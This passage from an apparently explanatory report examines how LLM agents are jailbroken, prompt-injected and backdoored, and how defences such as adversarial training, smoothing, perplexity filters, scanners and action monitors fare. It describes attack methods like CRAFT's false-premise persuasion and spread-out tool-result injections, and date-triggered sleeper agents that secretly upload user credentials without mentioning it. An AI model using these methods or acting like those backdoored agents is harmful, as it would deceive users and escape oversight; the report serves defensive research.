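Tool calls can escalate in the same way. Jiang and colleagues got Claude 4.5 Sonnet to complete 73.3% of forbidden tasks by splitting them into calls that each looked harmless. Persuading it to take on a whole malicious task worked 27.2% of the time. The split tasks were allowed up to 20 turns and the persuasion attempts only 7, so the gap is partly due to the extra turns.

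### The arithmetic of repetition

An attacker who learns nothing from the replies can still try again. If every attempt has the same chance p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 5% and N = 20, this gives 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

We can check that formula against several published tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes running five attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 25 times each. VentureBeat covers Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for Opus 5. The last column below applies the formula to each single-attempt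 rate.

| Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong injections (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 80% within 25 | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, no safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | over 99.9% |
| Opus 5, indirect injection (Schneier on Security) | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

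The attacks and settings differ too much for the rows to rank the models, but the formula's estimate is too high in every row, probably because the 5% in such a calculation is an average over unequal targets. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success against half the targets and no chance against the other half. The average is still 5%, but 20 attempts succeed against only 44% of the targets, and more attempts can never raise that above 50%. In an extreme case of unequal targets, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed.

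Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a formula for jailbreaks. Each harmful request has its own chance of success, drawn from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β. For large N, the average over all requests is

success within N attempts ≈ 1 − K × N^(−α),

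where K depends on α and β but not on N. A small α means that many requests have almost no chance of succeeding. With α = 0.25, ten times as many attempts reduce the share of requests that still fail by a factor of only 1.8, and with α = 1 by a factor of ten. A single-attempt rate is therefore a poor guide to which attack is more dangerous. In one of their tests on GPT-4.1-mini, the attack that was weaker on the first attempt had overtaken its rival by the fifteenth.

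### Why turns are not independent attempts

The turns of a conversation share a history, so one turn changes the odds of the next. Write p_t for the chance of success at turn t, given that every earlier turn failed. Then

P(success within T turns) = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_T).

If the chance of success on the first turn, p_1, is 5% and each refusal halves the chance on the next turn, the overall chance of success stays below 10% however long the conversation lasts. If the chance instead rises by one percentage point each turn, the overall chance reaches 96% by turn 20. Both patterns are plausible because the conversation history contains earlier refusals as well as concessions.

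Comparisons of single-turn and multi-turn attacks often don't show whether the extra success comes from escalating the conversation or from trying more times. *AutoAdv* (2025), a paper on automated jailbreaks, reports 35% success in one turn and 86% over five, and attributes the increase to gradually steering the conversation. But five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Some targets are harder to break than others, so five fresh attempts would probably have achieved less than that, and the conversation may have contributed something. *MT-JailBench* (2026) notes more generally that a higher success rate may come from better prompts, better decisions about when to retry, or just a larger search budget.

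Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, varied the attacker's memory and the agent's memory separately. In their main test, an attacking model had up to 15 rounds and could see all its earlier attempts and the replies, while the target had no memory of earlier rounds. The attacker's success rate rose from 0% in the first round to 7.9% within 15 rounds against Claude Opus 4.6, from 0% to 9.5% against GPT-5.4, and from 1.0% to 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates were still rising when the test stopped.

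In three of the scenarios, the team also tested an attacker that could not see its previous attempts or the replies. It won none of 36 contests, while the attacker that could see them won 13 of 36 with the same 15 attempts. In these scenarios, the attacker succeeded by using feedback, and repeated attempts without it had no measurable effect.

In another experiment, giving the target a memory had the opposite effect. The attacker's success rate fell from 57.4% against a target that forgot each round to 31.5% against one that remembered. Rewriting the attacker's instructions to suit a continuing conversation lowered the rate further, to 14.8%. An attacker who can open a new session after every refusal may therefore do better than one who keeps arguing in the same session. These experiments were small, with 54 contests per condition, and the attacker was a language model that may be worse at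 patient persuasion than a skilled person. The targets had no working tools, so success meant producing a forbidden output, not executing an action.

Jailbreak tests on newer models show a similar advantage for attackers who use feedback. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tried 7,826 harmful requests on three Anthropic models. A search that revised its prompts after reading the replies succeeded on 8.5% of the requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. Fixed disguises, which Franco tried on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, succeeded in at most 0.17% of attempts. The successful searches usually needed only one or two revisions. Fable 5.1 was also vulnerable without feedback, since a single persuasive rewording worked 7.6% of the time.

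### Arguing with an agent that has a written policy

A passenger who wants a refund that the rules forbid poses a similar threat to the dishonest bookkeeper, but in customer service. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) built an automated attacker called CRAFT to play this passenger. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which one language model plays a customer and another plays an airline or shop agent with tools and a written policy. They selected the 20 of its 50 airline tasks in which the customer wants something the policy prohibits, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket.

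CRAFT divides the work among four components. One finds the parts of the policy that bear on the request, another plans a false premise under which the request would be allowed, and a third lists true facts that the customer should keep quiet about. The last one holds the conversation and adapts to the agent's replies. An attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the specific forbidden action, so merely confusing it doesn't count. With GPT-4o as both attacker and agent, and four runs per task, the results were:

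| Customer's approach | Success in one run | Success in at least one of four runs |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Emotional appeals | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Direct prompt injection | 47.5% | 70.0% |
| Insistence | 47.5% | 65.0% |
| Ordinary cooperative customer | 42.5% | 60.0% |
| "Do Anything Now", a generic jailbreak | 35.0% | 50.0% |

GPT-4o broke the policy in 42.5% of runs even when the customer was cooperative and not trying to trick it. CRAFT raised that rate by 27.5 percentage points and emotional appeals raised it by only 7.5, while the generic jailbreak lowered it. Much of CRAFT's advantage comes from knowing the policy, since its success rate fell to 55.0% without the component that reads the rules and to 46.6% without the one that plans the false premise.

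However, CRAFT had the complete policy from the start, while a real passenger may have to infer it from refusals unless the airline publishes it. There were only 20 airline tasks, so each one can change the result by up to five percentage points. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

The results were very different in the shop tasks, where Nakash and colleagues added a rule that the agent must authenticate customers before sensitive actions. CRAFT got GPT-4o to break this rule in only 2.5% of runs. The weakest agent, running on Qwen2.5 70B, broke it in 31.7%. One plausible explanation is that the shop agent had a tool for authenticating customers, whereas an airline agent could accept a passenger's word about insurance or a medical emergency.

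The team tested three prompt-based defences on five models. Telling the model that the policy outranks the user did little. Repeating the full policy before every response helped somewhat, and repeating only the relevant passages helped most. But even against the best defence, CRAFT still succeeded more than 80% of the time after four attempts.

### A hostile participant

When several agents share a job and send each other messages, an attacker who controls one of them can answer objections from the others. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, compared this attacker with two that used fixed text. Their tests covered 238 harmful actions in five simulated settings, including travel planning and software development. The hostile agent continued its normal role while trying to persuade another agent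 to take the harmful action. The fixed attacks put a standard override message in either the user's request or a tool's output.

When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model ran all the agents, the hostile participant succeeded in 81.7% of cases, compared with 64.1% for the message in the user's request and 30.9% for the message in a tool's output. Nöther and colleagues conclude that agents manipulate other agents much more effectively than static text does.

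The comparison favours the hostile agent, though, because each agent in a system took a turn at being hostile, and the 81.7% counts a case as a success if any of them succeeded. Several attempts would raise the rate even if interaction added nothing. The advantage also disappears for some models. With Qwen3, the rates were 40.1% for the hostile agent and 40.6% for the message in the user's request, and with Mistral they were 58.7% and 57.8%.

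### Most outsiders get one shot

These results don't apply to every agent that reads email or browses the web. An outsider who plants an instruction in a web page usually can't see how the agent responds, and so can't adapt the attack. Chang, Jun and Lee (2026) state in *ChatInject* that indirect injection has to work on the first attempt because the attacker can't converse with the agent.

One attack imitates several turns by putting an invented conversation inside a single planted message. When the conversation was written in plain text, average success across six models rose from 5.2% to 20.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark but fell from 15.1% to 7.7% on InjecAgent, another benchmark. However long the conversation is, it remains a fixed input, because the attacker had to make up the agent's replies.

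An outsider can still adapt before the attack by rehearsing on a copy of the agent. Jain and colleagues recorded the messages from 62 successful contests and replayed them unchanged. The messages worked again in 67.2% of trials against the model they came from, and in 11.8% against the other two models. Someone who knows which model a company uses can therefore refine an attack on a copy and then send the result as a single email. If the agent answers its email, as many customer-service agents do, the outsider can also adapt to its replies during the attack.

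### How long tasks give outsiders more turns

A long task can let an outsider act repeatedly without any conversation. Suppose the invoice assistant has to fetch each invoice from a supplier's website. The supplier runs the server, sees every request arrive and decides what to send back. With c_t for the content the assistant reads at step t and a_t for its next tool call, the supplier can choose

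c_t = σ(c_1, a_1, …, c_{t−1}, a_{t−1}),

at least for the calls that reach the server. This is the bookkeeper's strategy again, with tool results as the messages and tool calls as the replies. An outsider who can only leave comments on someone else's website gets less out of a long task. Several planted comments give the attack several chances to take hold, but no feedback. If the agent saves any of the text to memory, the attack can also continue in later sessions.

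Jiang and colleagues compared a single planted message with injections spread over several tool results. The spread-out injections led the agent from its real task to the malicious one through plausible intermediate steps. They raised the attack's success rate from 2.1% to 21.5% for GPT-5.1 and from 62.5% to 79.9% for GPT-4o. The rate barely changed for Gemini 3 Flash (41.0% and 43.1%), and Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted both attacks every time. The extra turns explain only part of the difference, because the single message was a standard text from an older benchmark, while the spread-out injections were tailored to the task. The attacker could also see what the agent did, which is realistic for someone who runs the server.

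Even when an attack was spread over several turns, a classifier that scans tool results for instructions cut its success rate against GPT-4o from 79.9% to 12.7%. Repeating the user's request at every round reduced it only to 66.7%.

Longer attacks are also harder to complete, because they can fail at any step. If six steps each work 90% of the time, the whole chain works only 53% of the time. *ECLIPSE* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who can correct the agent when it strays from the planned chain. It tested seven agents on 120 malicious tasks, nearly all of which required at least five tool calls. The attack succeeded in up to 96.7% of cases without a defence and in up to 69.2% with a common safety filter. But this attacker is the user and also controls the descriptions and outputs of some tools, which is far more control than the sender of an invoice has.

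## Why do adversarial-example defences not stop instruction-level attacks?

Defences against adversarial examples make a model ignore changes that shouldn't affect its answer, such as slightly darker pixels in a scanned invoice. An instruction injected into an email changes the email's meaning, so most of these defences don't stop it. Adversarial training works against injections, but only if the developer trains the model on examples of injected instructions instead of pixel changes.

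### Adversarial training within a bound

Mądry and colleagues train a model on the most damaging inputs they can find for its current weights. In the notation of the first section, they look for weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

At each training step, the program first works on the inner part, the attacker's problem, by altering a batch of images to raise the loss as far as it can within S. It then works on the outer part, the developer's problem, by updating the weights so that the model classifies the altered images correctly. If the loss is small for every δ in S, no permitted change can fool the model on those images. The paper's best model for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, only partly achieved this, classifying 46% correctly under the strongest attacks tested.

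The method needs a set S that contains the attacks, and the correct answer y must be the same for every input in S. The altered scan meets both conditions, since no pixel changes by more than ε and the invoice is still for 480 euros.

An injected instruction has no natural S, the set of changes an attacker is allowed to make. Limiting pixel changes makes sense if a person might look at the image, but Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, point out that nobody checks a language model's inputs by eye. Only the context length limits the size of an attack, and that limit is too large to matter. They suggest limiting how much computation the attacker can use instead. This would restrict an attack that needs hundreds of thousands of model evaluations to find a working string, but it would hardly restrict an outsider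 who writes one persuasive paragraph.

The fixed answer y is harder to replace. Suppose an outsider adds a sentence to an email asking for the supplier list. The email now contains that request, so a summary that left it out would be incomplete. Whether the assistant should send the list depends on who is asking. The developer can't solve this by training the model to ignore every request in its data, because an invoice is also a request, and the bookkeeper wants the assistant to act on it.

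In 2023, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues also tried a rough form of adversarial training on a language model with 7 billion parameters. Generating optimised attacks at every step required too much computation, so they mixed human-written harmful prompts into the fine-tuning data and trained the model to refuse them. Optimised attacks still succeeded 95% to 96% of the time, compared with 96% without the extra training.

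### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training gives no proof that a particular answer is safe. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee for a different method. Their smoothed classifier g makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier f on all of them and returns the most common answer:

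g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c),

where ε is now Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel. Suppose f returns the top class with probability at least pA and every other class with probability at most pB. Then no change δ shorter than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter g's answer. The length of δ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

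The proof uses the classifier that is easiest to fool among all those with the same probabilities. With two classes, that classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, so the change moves the image straight towards the boundary. Moving the image a distance d lowers the top class's share of the votes from 90% to Φ(1.28 − d/σ). With σ = 0.5, that is 75% at d = 0.3 and exactly half at d = 0.64, where the top class loses its majority. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius can't be increased without knowing more about the classifier, because for any longer change, some classifier with the same probabilities would give a different answer.

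A radius of 0.64 is small even for images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it allows a change of 0.0064 in each of 10,000 pixels. The attack on the simple classifier in the first section changed 10,000 pixels by 0.02 each, a distance of 2. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the best smoothed classifiers gave a correct and guaranteed answer for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, but only 19% at a radius of 2.

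The formula for this radius doesn't apply to an injection. The outsider adds words to the email, which makes the text longer, so there is no list of pixel-like changes δ whose size could be compared with R.

Counting changed characters would give a distance between two texts, but not a useful radius. Changing 480 euros to 4,800 takes one or two character edits, while injecting a sentence may take eighty. A radius large enough to cover the injection would also require the model to give the same answer to invoices for very different amounts.

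### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapts smoothing to text. It defends against jailbreaks that use an *optimised suffix*, a string of apparent gibberish that a search program finds and the attacker appends to a forbidden request. Robey and colleagues noticed that these suffixes usually stop working if a few characters change. Their defence makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes q% of the characters in each and collects the model's responses. A judge then decides whether each response is a jailbreak, and the defence returns one that agrees with the majority.

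If α is the chance that scrambling a single copy defeats the attack, the vote defeats it with probability

Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 to N (for even N).

With ten copies and α = 0.8, that is 99.4%. With α = 0.2 it is 3.3%, so voting does worse than scrambling one copy. Robey and colleagues calculate α by assuming that an attack fails exactly when at least k characters of its suffix have changed. This assumption suits gibberish suffixes, which work only in nearly their exact form. A plainly worded instruction can work despite a few typos, because a model can still interpret it.

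In tests from 2023 and 2024, SmoothLLM worked better against optimised suffixes than against fluent prompts. The suffixes succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2, two open models, but less than 1% of the time against either once SmoothLLM scrambled enough copies of the prompt. SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a second language model writes fluent prompts and revises them after each reply, by only 60% across four models. It halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 but cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, so scrambling sometimes works against fluent prompts too.

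Scrambling also damages legitimate text. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) warns that it can leave ordinary prompts unintelligible. With 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. The damage would be worse for an agent that handles payments, since a 5% scramble would leave a 22-character account number intact only about a third of the time (0.95²² = 0.32).

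Even if the scrambling worked, the vote would be based on the wrong test. SmoothLLM's judge checks for objectionable content, so if all ten copies of an email made the assistant send out the supplier list, the judge would classify all ten responses as acceptable.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. It averages −log p(token | earlier tokens) over the text and flags the text if the average is above a threshold. When Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested such a filter on optimised suffixes for five small open models, it let through at most 1% of the attacked prompts.

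The perplexity filter's threshold was the highest perplexity of any plainly worded harmful request in the test set, so every one of those requests passed by construction. The filter separates gibberish from English, so an injection written in good English passes too. It also flagged 6% of ordinary prompts, or 9% in a version that checked the text in short windows. An accounting assistant might see more false alarms, because invoices are full of reference numbers and bank codes.

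When Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues added fluency to the attacker's objective for optimised suffixes, the attack soon became no more effective than the request without a suffix. They warned that this might only reflect how weak text optimisers were in 2023. Someone who writes an injection by hand, or has a language model write it, starts with fluent text and so doesn't have to trade effectiveness for fluency. In a comparison by Robey and colleagues, a perplexity filter stopped nearly all optimised suffixes but reduced the success of PAIR, which uses a language model to write its attacks, by only 32%.

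Paraphrasing a prompt has the same limitation, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the request and so would also keep an injected instruction. Paraphrasing cut the success of optimised attacks on Vicuna from 79% to 5% because it removed the gibberish suffix and Vicuna usually refused the remaining request. Another model, Alpaca, complied with 95% of harmful requests even without a suffix, and the attack still succeeded 88% of the time after paraphrasing.

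Later work found the same pattern. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) reports that perplexity filters easily detect gibberish but are less effective against other attacks. *MemPoison* (2026) tested a filter on natural-looking text planted in an agent's stored memory, and found that making the filter strict enough to help also made the agent noticeably less useful. The filters are still an easy precaution against gibberish, provided that another defence handles fluent attacks.

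### Training on instructions

Adversarial training can be used against injections if the developer redefines S and y. The training attacks become instructions i instead of pixel changes, and the correct answer becomes y₀, the response that the model would have given without the instruction:

minimise over θ: the average of [ max over i of L(θ; s, u, h, c ⊕ i, y₀) ].

A developer can obtain y₀ during training by running the model on the clean input before planting the instruction, but nobody can do this at run time, when no one knows whether an incoming email contains an attack.

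Chen, Peng and colleagues built a version of this in *SecPO* (October 2026). They took 19,157 ordinary examples, each with an instruction and some data, and planted a second instruction in the data. An attacking model then rewrote the planted instruction over 30 rounds, with eight versions per round. The team tested each version on the model in its current state of training and kept the most effective one. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end GPUs for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The team then reused the resulting attacks to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B.

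SecPO also measures training progress differently from Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence trained on simple, fixed injections. Meta-SecAlign's training objective compares the model with the undefended model's behaviour on the *attacked* input, which is the behaviour the developer wants to get rid of. SecPO uses the undefended model's behaviour on the *clean* input instead.

Suppose the undefended model favours the attacker's answer by 9 to 1 when the injection is present, and the user's answer by 99 to 1 when it is absent. A half-trained model that rates the two answers equally is already well ahead of the first ratio, which the old objective uses as its benchmark, so that objective gives only a weak training signal. SecPO still gives a strong signal because it uses the second ratio, and the model is far short of that.

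The team tested the defended Qwen model with three adaptive attacks that were not used in its training. Most of the tests used items from the dataset that Zverev and colleagues built to measure how well models separate instructions from data. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Test on Qwen3.6-27B | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks, 9,160 items | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
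| Genetic search, up to 800 attempts, 1,024 items | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Tree search, up to 800 attempts, 1,024 items | 100% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning, 10 attempts, 1,024 items | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| Genetic search on AgentDojo, up to 800 attempts, 80 cases | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

The highest success rate among the three adaptive attacks was 13.3% against SecPO and 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign, although different attacks produced the two figures. A developer who ran only the fixed attacks would have seen almost no difference between the two defences.

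Stronger training attacks were not enough on their own. With these attacks and the old objective, genetic search still succeeded on 60.9% of items, and the new objective reduced that to 13.3%. On the Llama model, the stronger attacks reduced the success rate more, from 89.1% to 29.2%, and the new objective lowered it to 12.3%. The defended Qwen model averaged 89.1% on six general tests, about the same as the original's 88.9%.

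The protection also carried over to instructions written on images, although all the training attacks were text. None of the image attacks succeeded within 1,600 attempts, whereas the same attacks succeeded in 77% to 100% of cases against Meta-SecAlign. This suggests that the model at least partly learned not to follow instructions in data, beyond recognising the wording of particular attacks.

On a harder benchmark of agent tasks, injections still succeeded in 140 of 1,838 cases, and in 75 of those the agent also completed the user's task. Many of these injections presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step, like the made-up company procedure for changing a supplier's bank details. In one case, a user asked the agent to repair a programming environment. A file in the project listed an unrelated piece of insecure code as a requirement, and the agent wrote and ran it.

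Such cases are hard because some steps in a project's files really are required. Chen and colleagues trained their model to disregard all instructions in data. They consider it an open problem to make a model follow such instructions only when they fit the user's request. Their defence also relies on the surrounding software to label untrusted text correctly, doesn't cover malicious users, and was tested on Qwen with its reasoning mode switched off. It raised the average cost of a successful AgentDojo attack from $5.92 to $34.90, which would not deter an attacker hoping to collect 9,000 euros on a false invoice.

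### Which instructions to train on

A developer who trains a model on attack instructions has no well-defined set S of allowed changes to search. For images, Mądry and colleagues started their search from 100,000 random points around the same picture and reached very similar losses each time, so one good search was a fair guide to what the others would find. A search for instructions can instead produce many rewordings of a single trick.

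In *PIPETTE* (November 2026), He, Wang and colleagues tested whether a larger collection of successful attacks makes a better training set. They ran two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks against two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 8B. PISmith collected more successful attacks than RL-Hammer on both models (7,132 to 4,282 on Qwen and 1,783 to 1,671 on Llama).

The team trained each model on each collection in two ways. Supervised training has the model copy correct actions, while reinforcement learning rewards it for completing the user's task without doing the attacker's. They then ran three unfamiliar attacks on 40 new tasks and recorded the worst result. The table's last column covers a third collection, made with PIPETTE's own attacker.

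| Tasks hijacked, out of 40 | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons with RL-Hammer's. Two of those gaps were only one or two tasks. The third was eight tasks, which would happen by chance about one time in fifteen, on a rough calculation that treats the tasks as independent. The 40 tasks were also unusually vulnerable, because the team picked ones where simple attacks had already worked against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*.

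PIPETTE's collection was the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen and 2,112 on Llama, and it gave the best defence every time, so size alone did no harm. He and colleagues propose that variety explains the difference. RL-Hammer and PISmith both have features meant to keep their attacks varied, but these features work on wording, and an attacker can satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PIPETTE has a language model describe how each successful attack redirects the agent, for example by claiming that the user's task is already finished. It then gives the attacker an extra reward for any success that the known tricks don't explain.

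The team measured how well each collection of attacks explains unfamiliar ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. PIPETTE's attacks on Qwen reached about 0.60, while RL-Hammer's levelled off near 0.20. A language model assigns these scores, and nobody has checked them against human judgement. The collections also differ in size and in how the attackers sampled them, so the team doesn't claim that variety is the only cause of the difference in scores.

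An agent may also be hijacked less often because training has made it worse at completing any task, including an attacker's. Supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama 8B completed from 40.2% to 15.5%. PIPETTE therefore adds its own training method, which teaches the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. The method also rewards individual words of the agent's output, not just the final outcome. With this method, Llama completed 41.2% of ordinary tasks.

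The complete system reduced the worst result for gpt-oss-20b, the most vulnerable model tested, from 37 hijacked tasks out of 40 to 4. The attackers had about 250 attempts per task and ran on a model with 4 billion parameters, so an attacker with more attempts or a larger model might well hijack more tasks.

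## Why do poisoning defences and runtime defences not replace each other?

SecPO and PIPETTE train a model to resist hostile text, and both assume that nobody has already tampered with the model. Poisoning defences are meant to ensure this by keeping the weights at the clean θ instead of the poisoned θ(P), in the notation of the first section. Even a perfect poisoning defence doesn't stop an injection, because an injection also works on θ. A planted trigger can look like ordinary text, so a defence that watches for hostile instructions may let it through.

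### Before and during training

The easiest precaution is to check each download against a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The data provider publishes the hash, and the developer compares it with the hash of the file that arrives. Vassilev and colleagues describe this as a basic check for web-scale datasets, where an attacker could take over a domain and substitute new content. A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the provider computed the hash. The contractor planted the payment backdoor while preparing the data, so those files would pass.

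Filtering examines the content of the data. One early method drops any sample that lowers the model's accuracy when the developer adds it. Others look for outliers in the model's internal representations of the samples. These filters work best when the attacker controls a large share of the data, and Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, consider it impractical to inspect every sample in a very large dataset. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a proof that, without assumptions about the attack, nothing distinguishes a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. For example, if the assistant always immediately paid past invoices that contained a certain phrase, that pattern could be a backdoor or a genuine company rule.

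Robust training accepts that some poison will get through. In one version, the developer splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and lets the models vote. Each poisoned sample lands in a single part, so p poisoned samples can corrupt at most p models. A corrupted model can at worst take a vote from the leading answer and give it to the runner-up, so the answer is safe if

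(votes for the leading answer) − (votes for the runner-up) > 2p.

With 100 models and a vote of 80 to 20, no set of 29 poisoned samples can change the answer, whatever the trigger looks like. But withstanding the 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues would take a lead of more than 500 votes, and training more than 500 large language models is impractical.

### Searching a finished model

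A company that downloads a finished model usually can't see the training data, so it has to examine the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner that does this. The scanner has the suspect model generate text without a prompt, in the hope that it will repeat memorised pieces of the poisoned data, including the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

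The approach suits triggers that are fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the sampling step on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 unprompted texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

Other searches have found weaknesses that nobody planted. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers, three gradient-based methods never found the planted trigger. They instead found generic suffixes that jailbreak the model without it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that reads part of the trigger from the weights without running the model. The method recovered nothing from any of 16 models when an attacker adapted to it.

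Inspecting weights can catch a kind of backdoor that data checks can't. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes backdoors that an attacker creates by editing the weights directly, without poisoning any data. Both a language model acting as auditor and a set of simple measurements could identify the edited models.

### Repairing a poisoned model

A scanner can detect a backdoor but not remove it. The main recourse for a company with a flagged model is to discard it, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*. A 2024 result counts against relying on more training with clean data instead. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues planted harmful behaviour that appeared on cues such as the stated year. The behaviour persisted through safety training, according to the summary in *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026).

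Later work softens that conclusion somewhat. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. It also reports that simple classifiers could detect from a model's internal activations when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. They scored above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, although an attacker who trains against a known classifier may be able to evade it. The evidence on unlearning, which tries to delete particular knowledge from a finished model, is less reassuring. Vassilev and colleagues cite attacks that recovered supposedly deleted data.

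### Why clean data does not prevent injection

Suppose the company that sells the invoice assistant has ensured that every file matches its hash, no training sample came from an attacker and the weights contain no backdoor. An outsider can still email a false approval written in the bookkeeper's style, and the assistant may pay.

An agent that follows an injected instruction to make a payment does so because fine-tuning taught it to act on requests, using thousands of honest examples of an assistant doing what a person asks. Filtering out those examples would also remove the agent's ability to act on legitimate requests. Poison forensics, a technique that traces an attack back to the malicious training samples behind it, would find nothing because there are no such samples. Developers can use training to make injections less effective, as SecPO does, but they do it by adding examples of attacks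 rather than removing corrupt records.

### A trigger that contains no instruction

Pallakonda and colleagues built the opposite case, an agent that misbehaves when nothing in its input is suspicious. They generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant does software work through shell commands, and made two copies of each. The clean copy had a system date before 2026, while the poisoned copy had a date in 2026 and one extra command that uploaded the user's credentials. Nothing else differed, so the assistant's reply to the user never mentioned the upload.

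They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on both sets of copies. The resulting agents attempted the upload on at least 99.6% of test requests dated 2026 and on at most 0.6% of the others. In the main test, no reply mentioned the upload. A control model, fine-tuned only on the clean copies, never attempted the upload.

A filter that looks for instructions in incoming text would miss this trigger, because a date isn't an instruction. Training a model to rank instructions by role doesn't help either, because there is no low-ranking instruction to ignore and the date sits in the system prompt, the text the model should trust most. Removing the trigger would work only if the defender already knew what it was.

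Backdoors can have triggers other than dates. *Lethe* (2025) lists backdoors that respond to a topic or a writing style, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites one triggered by small strings scattered over a conversation. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find any of these. Pallakonda and colleagues could not distinguish their backdoored agents from the clean control on four safety and factuality benchmarks, because the benchmarks never included the trigger.

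Checking actions did work. A small classifier screened every tool call and passed the most suspicious to a language model, which read the conversation and judged whether the user's request justified the call. Together they caught every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls, compared with 16.35% for the classifier alone. All the malicious calls contained the same upload command, so the perfect detection rate applies only to that payload. The invoice backdoor would be harder to catch because its harmful call is a payment to a supplier, made just after the bookkeeper has asked for payments.

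Defenders who hold the weights can also run the model at a high *temperature*, a setting that makes it choose less likely words more often. At the highest temperature, the poisoned agents attempted the upload on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests, while the clean control never attempted it in 12,000 trials across the temperatures. The team recognised the upload by its text, which a real investigator would not know in advance.

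### Backdoors that switch off injection defences

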